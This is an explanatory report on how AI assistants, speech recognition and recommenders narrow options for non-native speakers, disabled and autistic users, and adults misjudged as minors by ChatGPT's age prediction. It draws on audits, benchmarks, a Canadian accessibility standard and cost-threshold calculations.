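| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

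The last column uses clinicians' judgments, which covered only some of the messages. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", which is too strong because the 7-point figure includes changes in both directions. The average shift toward self-care was 4.6 points, and for typos alone it wasn't statistically significant.

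Overall accuracy didn't change on these messages, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the shift toward self-care. In a separate test using written cases and simulated conversations, the models' diagnoses were 6.5 to 7.5 points less accurate when the text had typos.

Typos are also a weak substitute for non-native English, which differs in grammar and word choice, and many native speakers make typos. Gourabathina and colleagues didn't test whether the models associated typos with foreign patients. The models may have learned that association, or they may be sensitive to any unusual text, including capital letters, which also changed the advice.

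A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It compared five models with ten physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and changes in wording often increased this tendency. The study tested gender and tone but not typos, so it provides little evidence about non-native speakers in particular. It also used newer models and different cases, which may explain why the advice shifted the other way.

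Both studies found that wording can change a model's advice. The researchers repeated their analysis using only the cases where rewording did not change the physicians' majority recommendation. In these cases, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, fell by 13.0. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, fell by only 1.3 points, but it had the lowest accuracy on the original messages.

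The advice is therefore less reliable for people who write in certain ways, but it doesn't consistently recommend less care for them. If it recommends unnecessary care, they may pay for a test or miss work for an appointment.

### Accented speech

Voice assistants often use speech recognition software to turn speech into text first. If the software gets the name of a film wrong, the assistant may never include that film among its options, even if it models the user's tastes well. This narrows what the user can reach by voice, although they could still type the title.

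The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. In 2005, the best systems had error rates of about 20% to 30%. The best systems today average about 4.4% on a leading public benchmark, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026).

Error rates differ widely between accents, which the averages don't show. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English.

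The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of about 10 points. In the other, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the historical average.

These figures are the worst case in each set, and some come from systems that aren't the best available. Meta's MMS, for example, was meant to cover many more languages, and its error rate on one accent was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it. The gaps are probably smaller for a typical accent and a leading system.

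More recent tests still show gaps. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, by Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice AI company, reports error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for people who speak English as a second language as for native speakers. In *CARB*, Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) recorded 138 people from 54 countries and tested eight systems. Error rates were 1.4 to 2.3 times as high for people with heavy accents as for native speakers.

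Short answers had the highest error rates, ranging from 34% to 68% for single words, partly because the researchers deliberately included words that sound alike, such as "species" and "spices". Longer sentences give a system more context, but people often answer an assistant's question with a single word.

The researchers also asked three English tutors to judge the pronunciation of two of the speakers. Even the best system made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted. The tutors often disagreed, but the result suggests that a system can fail on speech that people find acceptable.

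Word error rates can also understate how much errors affect a request, because they count a misheard "the" the same as a misheard name. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech report how well systems recognize names and other key words. If each word independently has a 5% chance of error, a system gets a two-word title right about 90% of the time. At 20%, it gets the title right only 64% of the time, and it may do worse on unusual names.

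Uncertainty has a clearer role in speech recognition than in the tests of written English. Al-Ali and colleagues explain that when a sound is ambiguous, a system relies more on which words are likely. Suppose someone asks for a documentary about spices, but requests for documentaries about species are four times as common. If the sound fits "spices" ten times as well as "species", the odds are 10 to 4 in favor of "spices", and the system chooses correctly. If the system has little data on the person's accent, the sound might fit "spices" only twice as well. The odds are then 4 to 2 in favor of "species", and the system offers only wildlife films.

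This works like shrinkage toward what most people say. It also resembles popularity bias, but it happens before the recommender ranks anything. If the recommender gets only the final text, its input doesn't show that the word was uncertain. None of these studies measured how uncertain the systems were, so the example shows how such errors could arise, but we don't know what share of real errors arise this way.

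The underlying cause is probably a lack of data about the accent, which more data about one user's tastes wouldn't fix. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes earlier work on Jamaican Patois in which OpenAI's Whisper system had an error rate of 89%. A smaller version of Whisper had an error rate of 30% after extra training on Patois recordings. The researchers had collected about 43 hours of Patois speech, while the original Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio.

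Developers may also not notice when a new system gets worse for some accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports for the systems they studied, and only 12 considered accent diversity.

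## Do assistants narrow the options of disabled people?

Assistants can narrow disabled people's options by steering them away from some choices or by failing to understand their requests. The best evidence of steering comes from an audit in which six language models gave more cautious social advice to users who said they were autistic. Some autistic people who saw this kind of advice liked it, so the change isn't always a loss.

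### Telling an assistant about autism

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) started with 12 common stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. For each one, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable choices. In the dilemma for introversion, a tired person could join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. Six models then each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, for a total of 120 scenarios per stereotype.

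Each model answered every scenario ten times under each of four conditions: the user said nothing about themselves, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotyped trait, or claimed its opposite. In total, the models gave about 345,000 answers.

The two trait conditions tested whether the scenarios could reveal stereotyping. If a model advises introverts and extroverts differently, its advice to an autistic user can show whether it treats that person like an introvert. The stated trait significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

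Disclosing autism changed the advice in 36 of the 72. The largest effects were on social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline 892 times out of 1,200 when they disclosed autism, but only 186 times when they said nothing about themselves. These are the percentages of answers that advised declining, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Model | Extroverted | Nothing stated | Introverted | Autistic |
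|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 16 | 56 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 40 | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 37 | 54 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28 | 40 | 50 | 84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 44 | 55 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 34 | 41 | 61 |

In five of the six models, saying "I am autistic" had a larger effect than using words like "introverted" or "shy", although those words describe a preference about company much more directly. In the sixth, Gemini, the effects were equal.

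Disclosure also made all six models more likely to recommend a familiar favorite over something new. DeepSeek did so 73% of the time with disclosure and 20% without. Five models became more likely to advise against a date, and five became less likely to recommend confronting someone.

Some advice to autistic users was less cautious. GPT-4o mini told them to push for their own unusual idea in a group project 82% of the time, compared with 70% for users who didn't mention autism. It was also more likely to recommend that autistic users ask a coworker to stop an annoying habit. No model was significantly more likely to tell autistic users to give up on a hard intellectual problem.

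### Do stereotypes explain the change?

Stereotypes seem to explain only part of the change in advice. Wohn and colleagues checked whether mentioning autism changed the advice most in the same scenarios where mentioning the stereotyped trait did. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the models' average correlations ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. The researchers suggest that the models may also tend to be cautious in general, or may tailor their answers to what autistic people supposedly want to hear.

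Random variation probably lowered these correlations, because each model answered a scenario only ten times per condition. In about a third of sets of ten answers, a model that recommends an option half the time on average will recommend it three or fewer times, or seven or more. The two effects could therefore actually match more closely than these correlations show.

The results on confrontation are harder to explain by the stereotype the researchers linked to them, that autistic people are dangerous. Llama and DeepSeek were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves dangerous or threatening than to users who called themselves calm. But both models were less likely to recommend it to autistic users. The results may instead reflect an assumption that autistic people find conflict stressful.

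The study has other limits. The models had to choose one of two options, so they couldn't ask a question or suggest going for half an hour. For the same reason, the study can't show whether autistic users get shorter lists of suggestions. The scenarios were synthetic, and the users disclosed autism in a single blunt sentence. All six models are more than a year old.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't explain it

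Four of the six models gave more one-sided advice about social invitations when users disclosed autism. Llama, for example, went from advising 60% of users to accept to advising 84% to decline. If uncertainty alone caused steering, the disclosure should not have made the advice more one-sided, because it gave the models more information about the user.

Before disclosure, Claude and DeepSeek leaned fairly strongly toward going out. After disclosure, they leaned almost as strongly toward staying home. The default advice therefore steered people too, and it could have been bad for someone who needed rest.

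A made-up example shows how a small difference between groups can have such a large effect. Suppose that after a long day, 45% of all users and 60% of autistic users would be happier staying home. An assistant that always recommends the likelier choice would tell everyone to go out if it had no information about them. If it had information about who is autistic, it would tell all of those users to stay home, even though it would be about equally uncertain in both cases.

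In this example, disclosure makes the advice right for 60% of autistic users instead of 40%. But the other 40% would have received better advice if they had not disclosed. Steck's example of a viewer with mixed tastes shows the same problem, since a system that maximizes accuracy recommends only romances to that viewer. Here, the assistant gives the same answer to everyone in a mixed group.

Uncertainty may still play some part. The model can infer little from the label "autistic" about whether a person enjoys parties, and it might rely less on the label if it had better information about that person. The audit didn't test this, because no user both disclosed autism and described their own preferences.

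### Could the cautious advice be good tailoring?

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States about the results. Each saw three charts showing how disclosure changed the models' choices and three pairs of longer replies written with and without disclosure. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so.

Some autistic users felt supported by the chatbots' cautious advice. One appreciated it because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Others found it infantilizing. One said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some users liked the caution in one situation and disliked it in another. Eugenia Rho, who guided the research team, said that "one user's bias could be another user's personalization" (Petrova, 2026, *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*).

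Most participants, including some who harshly criticized the replies, said they would disclose their autism if they asked an assistant for social advice. Several liked that the replies to autistic users contained more specific steps. An assistant can therefore steer someone away from a party and still give more usable advice about the remaining options.

Participants also tended to judge the advice more favorably after reading the model's reasons. One thought the model was being condescending until they read its explanation about the user's comfort. Such explanations may sound sincere but be inaccurate, since a model's stated reason isn't necessarily what caused its answer. A user who sees one well-explained reply also can't tell how often the model gives the same advice to other autistic people.

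Tailoring advice to autistic people is easier to justify when it encourages rest than when it discourages dating. Accepting an invitation after a draining day could lead to burnout, so advice to rest may suit many autistic people. But Wohn and colleagues cite research that autistic people are about as interested in romance as other people but have fewer opportunities and face more difficulties. An assistant that advises them to stay home could reduce those opportunities further.

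Researchers could start gathering better evidence by asking large numbers of autistic and non-autistic people what advice they would prefer in the same scenarios. If 75% of autistic people and 40% of non-autistic people wanted to decline an invitation, most of the shift in the table would look like reasonable tailoring. If both figures were 40%, the shift would look like stereotyping.

A second test would add personal details, such as an autistic user saying that she loves parties and has been lonely for months. An assistant that tailors its advice well should take these details into account. If it still tells her to stay home much more often than it tells a non-autistic user who gives the same details, the assistant is giving the label more weight than what she said about herself. Researchers could also follow people after they act on the advice and ask whether they regret it. The audit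 did none of this, so its evidence that the advice changed is much stronger than its evidence that the change was harmful.

### Voices that a system can't produce

An assistant may also fail to give users what they want even when they describe it in detail. *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, by Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of people in eight countries who use communication aids that speak for them in a synthetic voice. The researchers kept 53 of 692 responses because many of the others seemed to come from bots or people who didn't use such aids.

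Respondents rated their satisfaction with their current voice at 3.4 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.6 for the eight non-binary respondents and 3.6 for everyone else. It was 2.7 for the ten people born outside the United States and 3.6 for those born there. These groups are small, but in the comments, non-binary respondents described having to choose between male, female and child voices, and some Spanish speakers said they had no voice from their own country.

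Every group had trouble personalizing a voice, and 57% of all respondents rated the ease of doing so at 1 or 2 out of 5. One respondent tried to record their own voice, but found the recordings hard to finish and thought the result sounded American. People who have never been able to speak clearly can't use this option.

The researchers then interviewed six users and had them describe their ideal voice to ElevenLabs, a commercial program that creates voices from written descriptions. In a second round, a chatbot asked each user ten questions about their background and wrote the description for them. The users heard three candidate voices in each round.

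One participant asked for a gender-neutral voice that spoke English with a Boston accent and switched into Mandarin. The program kept producing gendered voices, skipped some of the Mandarin, and added a Chinese accent to the English, which the participant found stereotypical. The description was precise, so uncertainty about what the participant wanted probably doesn't explain these failures.

Weinberg and colleagues attribute such failures to a "representational floor", meaning that the system can't produce some identities because of its training data and design. Voices for those identities would be unreachable, in the sense used earlier for recommender systems. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine ElevenLabs' training data, and a few failed descriptions can't prove that no description would work.

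Another participant, a 36-year-old Black man who had used communication aids since childhood, had never heard a synthetic voice that sounded like him. His own description of the voice he wanted was short, but after answering the chatbot's questions he chose one that reminded him of his late stepfather. ElevenLabs could produce a voice that suited him, but his device had never offered one, and he may have needed help to describe it.

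Limited options can also change what people want. An Argentine man had used a Mexican voice called Rodrigo for so long that it had become part of his identity and his career in radio. When he sent friends a clip of an Argentine voice, they told him it wasn't him. A system that learned only from his behavior might infer that he had preferred a Mexican voice all along.

### Speech that a system can't understand

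Many disabled people have trouble getting a voice assistant to recognize their speech. As with accented speech, the software may get a key word wrong before the assistant compares any options. Someone with an accent can often type the request instead, but voice control may be the only practical choice for a person with limited movement. Some conditions that limit movement, such as cerebral palsy, also cause dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech.

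In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got about 1% to 2% of words wrong, close to benchmark results for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than 51% of words wrong.

With only eight speakers, the exact figures could be quite different for other people. The range is still informative, because an average would not show that the services work well for some speakers and are almost useless for others.

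Some of the errors were easy to reduce. GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely impaired English speech as another language. Telling it to write down exactly what the person said lowered its error rate for severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, mostly because it switched languages less often. Similar instructions didn't consistently help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made their transcripts worse.

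*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether speech systems do better when given information about a speaker's condition. The test used 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system without extra training had an error rate of 13.4%.

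Ten models received the speaker's diagnosis and, in some tests, clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice. For nine models, this information made almost no difference or increased transcription errors. The tenth improved only because the longer instructions stopped it from describing the audio instead of transcribing it. In a follow-up with two models, another speaker's clinical details or unrelated text also increased errors, so the facts about the speaker didn't cause the increase.

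A diagnosis therefore changed social advice considerably but barely helped speech recognition. We can't assume in either case that giving an assistant one more fact about a person will make it serve them better.

Training on recordings helped much more. When Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral, an open model, on some speakers with these conditions and tested it on others, its error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. If errors were independent, the chance of getting every word of a five-word request right would rise from 47% to 71%. Adding the clinical details after training lowered the error rate by only another 0.1 percentage points, which could be chance.

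Other results support the value of more recordings. The Speech Accessibility Project collected more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with speech disabilities. The best team in a competition using these recordings reached an error rate of 8.11% (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). Moure and colleagues cite a system that reached an error rate of about 5% by using a few examples of the same person's speech. We can't use these figures to rank the methods because the tests used different recordings, but they suggest that systems can learn both from similar speakers and from the individual.

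### Treviranus's argument about averages

Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, argues that more data about disabled people often won't fix a system that serves them badly. Since 1979, she has asked people what they need to thrive. When she plots their answers, about 80% cluster in the middle fifth of the space, and the rest scatter widely across the other four-fifths. Disabled people's needs tend to be near the edges, far from the average and from one another.

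Treviranus calls this pattern the "human starburst". According to her University Affairs article, *The tyranny of the average*, statistical findings are accurate for the average person, less accurate for people farther from the average, and wrong for people at the edges. The data are informal, and the pattern is better read as an illustration of how human needs vary than as a measurement.

She distinguishes two problems. One is missing data, which developers can fix by including more disabled people. The other is that a system may look for one pattern in a group whose members have little in common. In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), she says that the only characteristic disabled people share in the data is their distance from the average. In an earlier talk for the W3C, which develops web standards, she described statistical methods' bias against outliers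 as more fundamental than gaps in the data or biased labels.

Guo and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI may overlook disabled people as outliers even if the training data include them. Wald describes disability as the most heterogeneous characteristic that Britain's Equality Act protects. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) cites both.

Treviranus's main example comes from 2013, when she tested software that would decide whether a self-driving car should proceed through an intersection. She used footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward. Every system chose to proceed, and the car would have hit her friend. After the developers added data about wheelchair users, Treviranus retested the systems, and they made the same choice with greater confidence.

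A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a system starts with the equivalent of two observations, one of a wheelchair user moving forward and one of a wheelchair user moving backward. It then sees eight wheelchair users, all moving forward, and estimates a 9/10 chance that the next one will too. After 98 in total, all still moving forward, it estimates 99/100. The system has become more certain, but its prediction is worse for Treviranus's friend, who moves backward.

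The example is good evidence that lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee better treatment, but weaker evidence that data can't help. Many recordings of people who move backward might have fixed the problem. So might a system that relied more on the chair's actual movement than on what wheelchair users usually do. Treviranus gives no error rates, and the systems were early ones. She says developers still haven't solved the problem, but doesn't describe a recent test.

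The speech results contradict the strongest version of her argument. Training on some people with speech disabilities halved the errors for others, so their speech evidently shares patterns that a model can learn.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of this claim. Before training, error rates rose sharply with the severity of a person's condition, especially for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Even if the average error rate falls, some of these people could be left with software that still doesn't work for them. For someone whose speech is unlike anyone else's, recordings of that person may help more than thousands of hours of recordings from other people.

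The argument applies somewhat differently to the autism audit. More text about autistic people might give a model a more accurate picture of what they typically want. But the interviews showed that autistic people want different things, so a more accurate average wouldn't be enough to predict what a particular user wants. Several participants preferred to describe their own traits and needs and wanted control over how an assistant used information about their identity.

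### What Canada's standard requires

Treviranus's argument now appears in a national standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2, 2025). The standard defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. It distinguishes this harm from biased data and states that proportional representation in the data can't fix it. According to OCAD University, Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the standard, so it isn't independent support for her view.

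Economists usually use "statistical discrimination" differently, to mean treating a person according to a group average or a noisy signal because there is little information about the individual. An assistant that tells an autistic user to stay home because it associates autism with avoiding parties would be discriminating in this sense. Under the Canadian definition, the harm doesn't require a group label, so a system that has no information about a person's disability could still fail them because their behavior is rare.

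The standard doesn't reject better data. It requires organizations to make sure that training data don't underrepresent or misrepresent disabled people, to tune systems so that they work comparably well for them, and to report their results separately. But it also requires more than this, because it assumes that many disabled people will remain outliers:

- Organizations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative. The alternative has to be as available, timely, affordable and convenient.
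- When an organization considers AI as an accommodation, it must look for possible inequities together with the person who would use it. A deaf person, for example, should be able to choose a human sign language interpreter at any time.
- Staff must be able to recognize when a person is so unlike the people in the data that the system shouldn't help decide about them at all.
- AI systems must not repeat or spread stereotypes about disabled people.

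Letting people deal with a human instead of the AI system could give them more options even if the model never improves. But it would cost organizations money, and people who have to ask for it may need to reveal a disability. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it.

The standard applies less clearly to assistants. Its consent rule covers "AI-assisted decisions", but the standard doesn't specify whether these include advice about a party or a list of films. The rule on stereotypes is broader and could apply to the kind of advice in the autism audit. But it gives no test for distinguishing a stereotype from useful tailoring, so a developer would still need to find out what autistic users want.

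## When do companies restrict users on purpose because they are unsure who they are?

Companies restrict users whose age they are unsure of when they consider failing to identify a child much worse than restricting an adult. ChatGPT, for example, estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and OpenAI's stated policy is to apply extra restrictions when it isn't confident about the user's age. We don't know how many adults this affects, and in one test the system left accounts unrestricted even though their users repeatedly said they were 13.

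The uncertainty here is about a person's age, while earlier sections dealt with uncertainty about what a person wants. ChatGPT may refuse an adult's clear request to role-play a violent scene because OpenAI is unsure of their age.

### How the rule developed

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that if it wasn't confident about a user's age or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience", and adults could then prove their age to unlock the rest (*Building towards age prediction*, 2025). At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the risks of chatbots for children, and the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, had sued OpenAI, according to Black Belt News Network's *Teen users will be directed to a stricter version of ChatGPT*.

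OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system to consumer accounts in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four signals: the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active, and patterns of use over time. A more recent OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at signup. It can also change, so a user can lose access to the adult version.

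In its May 2026 policy paper *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI confirmed that the default also covers people who use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI also asked for European rules requiring every AI provider to do something similar. If regulators agreed, an adult whose age was in doubt would find it harder to switch to a less cautious competitor.

OpenAI named the restricted version ChatGPT for Teens and added more features that August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), people go into it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Neither the announcement nor the current help pages on age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens mention people whose age is uncertain. But OpenAI's *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, which compares the adult and teen versions, still includes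 the default for users whose age the company isn't confident about.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has promised "a safer experience" in uncertain cases, which is vaguer than its earlier promise of "the under-18 experience" and may differ from it. Soon after the August launch, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media asked how easily a teen stuck on homework could get the answer from a logged-out session. That would be easy if logged-out users get the content limits but not the study tools.

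### What a restricted user loses

The teen version limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also limits content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. When a user seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, it can steer them toward Study Mode, which guides them through a problem step by step. It also shows break reminders more often. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, safe search is on by default for teens in Atlas, the company's web browser, while some adults can turn it off.

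Most of ChatGPT still works for users treated as teens, and they see no ads. An adult mistakenly treated as a teen might never notice if they mainly ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets, but a novelist who writes violent scenes would notice quickly.

The stakes may rise if OpenAI adds more features that only adults can use. In March 2026 it indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" for erotic chats but said the feature was still coming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

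### The threshold

A simple cost calculation shows why a company might restrict someone who is probably an adult. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, *A* the cost of restricting an adult and *M* the cost of missing a minor. Restricting the account has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Restriction is cheaper when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

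If restricting an adult is as bad as missing a minor, the threshold is 0.5, and the company restricts only accounts that probably belong to minors. If missing a minor is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The company then restricts an account with a 0.15 chance of belonging to a minor, although it is probably an adult's. Among 100 such accounts, it restricts 85 adults to protect 15 minors. If each restricted adult counts as one unit of harm, restricting all 100 accounts causes 85 units, while restricting none causes 15 × 9 = 135.

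These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its threshold. But in its September 2025 plan, OpenAI put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, which suggests a threshold well below 0.5.

The effect of having little history depends on how common minors are. Suppose that 15% of new accounts belong to minors and that the system knows nothing else about a new user. This is what happens to three adults when the threshold is 0.1:

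| Adult user | Estimated chance of being a minor | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of not restricting | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just joined | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Restricted |
| Behaves in a way that is three times as common among adults | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.50 | Adult |
| Behaves in a way that is twice as common among minors | 0.26 | 0.74 | 2.35 | Restricted |

The first person is a cold-start user, someone the system has little data on, so more history could solve the problem. More of the same history would make the problem worse for the third person, whom the system has misread and who may be, for example, a 30-year-old relearning algebra late at night.

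If only 8% of new accounts belonged to minors, the first person would get the adult version, because 8% is below the threshold. Under this rule, a lack of information leads to restriction only if the share of minors among new accounts is above the threshold. OpenAI's stated policy seems to be stricter, since it treats incomplete information as a reason for caution in itself. This makes it similar to the cautious ranking rules that subtract a margin for uncertainty.

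A company may also weigh the two mistakes differently than its users do. It can be sued if it mistakes a minor for an adult, while an adult it wrongly restricts may cancel a subscription. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) reports that the teen version followed criticism and legal complaints that ChatGPT had driven some users to suicide.

### How often is the system wrong?

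OpenAI's announcements and help pages don't give an error rate for adults or minors. The only figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported, according to The Decoder, that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The newspaper also reported that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would have missed about 12 million, but some presumably gave their real age, and the system may have improved since then.

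That figure doesn't measure how many adults ended up in the teen version. Lowering the threshold for treating someone as a minor usually catches more minors but also restricts more adults. If the system wrongly restricted even 1% of adults, that would be a million people for every 100 million adult users.

So far, the evidence about adults consists of complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who were put in teen mode. It suggests that this may be especially likely to happen to adults who have new accounts, use ChatGPT late at night or ask about topics that interest teens. That is plausible given the signals OpenAI uses, but the company hasn't published how much weight it gives each one.

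We also can't tell from complaints whether uncertainty caused the restriction. An adult may be in teen mode because the system was unsure of their age or because it confidently misclassified them as a teen. The written policy is good evidence that OpenAI means to restrict people when it is unsure, but we don't know how many adults are restricted for that reason.

An October 2026 test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute raises doubts about how well the default works in practice. Fowler (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts that ChatGPT classified as adult. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and later wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT responded to the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

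The testers were adults posing as teens, so some of the other signals may have correctly pointed to adults. Still, repeated claims to be 13 should have somewhat lowered the system's confidence that they were adults. Either that confidence stayed high, or low confidence doesn't trigger the default as reliably as OpenAI's policy suggests. If it stayed high, the default couldn't have helped, because it applies only when confidence is low.

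### Getting the options back

Adults can regain the full version by verifying their age, and OpenAI then stops predicting it. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may require both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona.

Some people still object, including a Reddit user quoted by TechRadar who threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others may be willing but unable to verify, since not everyone has the required document showing their full name, date of birth and photo. A live selfie may also be difficult for some blind people and for people who can't hold a phone steady. Someone who looks young might fail the face check and then need a document. OpenAI's help pages don't include figures on how many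 adults fail verification or give up.

Verification isn't open to every account, either. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its more recent help page on age prediction, availability varies by account. Adults who lost the adult version after an updated prediction can verify at any time, but others have to check whether they have the option. Adults restricted from the start may therefore have a less certain way to remove the restrictions than those who had the adult version first. Logged-out users have to sign in to verify, which means giving up some anonymity.

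The right threshold depends on how easily a person can verify their age. Suppose restricting an adult does 1 unit of harm if they can verify in a minute but 9 if they can't verify at all, and missing a minor also does 9. For someone who can't verify, the threshold should be 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5, so the company shouldn't restrict them if the probability that they are a minor is 0.15. But the company usually can't tell in advance who will find verification hard, and a single low threshold harms those people most.

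### YouTube

YouTube also estimates users' ages from their account history and viewing habits, according to Black Belt News Network. Biometric Update, a trade publication, considers ChatGPT's system the same kind of technology because both infer age from how a person uses the service. Android Authority expected ChatGPT's system to make mistakes "just like YouTube's tool does". Adults have complained about age estimates on both YouTube and Instagram, according to TechRadar.

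Viewing habits, like chat topics, can mislead a system about a user's age. An adult who likes cartoons, or puts them on for their children, may look younger to it. The complaints about YouTube show that such errors also happen outside chatbots. But the complaints are weaker evidence that companies restrict users because they are unsure of their age, since an adult whom YouTube confidently mistakes for a teen would complain too.

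### Is the caution justified?

The best argument for the policy is that wrongly restricting an adult usually does far less harm than failing to restrict a vulnerable teen. The adult usually loses access to some content and can often get it back, while a teen who gets detailed content about self-harm may suffer permanent injury or die. Teens can also enter a false date of birth, so a company that trusted the stated age would miss many of them. If it waited until it was sure of a user's age, it would leave new teen users unprotected.

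The alternatives also have drawbacks. Requiring identification from everyone would burden all adults instead of only those the system is unsure about. Limiting ChatGPT to adults until its teen protections work, as Fowler wants OpenAI to do, would take it away from teens who use it well. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This ban would need age checks too, and an adult who failed one would lose the whole service instead of part of it.

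The policy's benefit also depends on how well the teen version protects minors, and the evidence is mixed. In the tests Fowler describes, the teen version refused sexual role play and encouraged teens to talk to a trusted adult more often than ChatGPT had before the August launch. But on prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

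Alerts to parents were also unreliable. On new accounts linked to a parent, testers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering one. The four alerts they received all came from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but the testers saw failures well after that. Having little history may therefore mean less protection for teens as well as fewer options for adults.

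More recently, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate tested teen accounts with risky requests. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that harmful responses rose to 82% when the researchers disguised the requests. A determined teen could get similar results, but the rate is probably lower in ordinary conversations.

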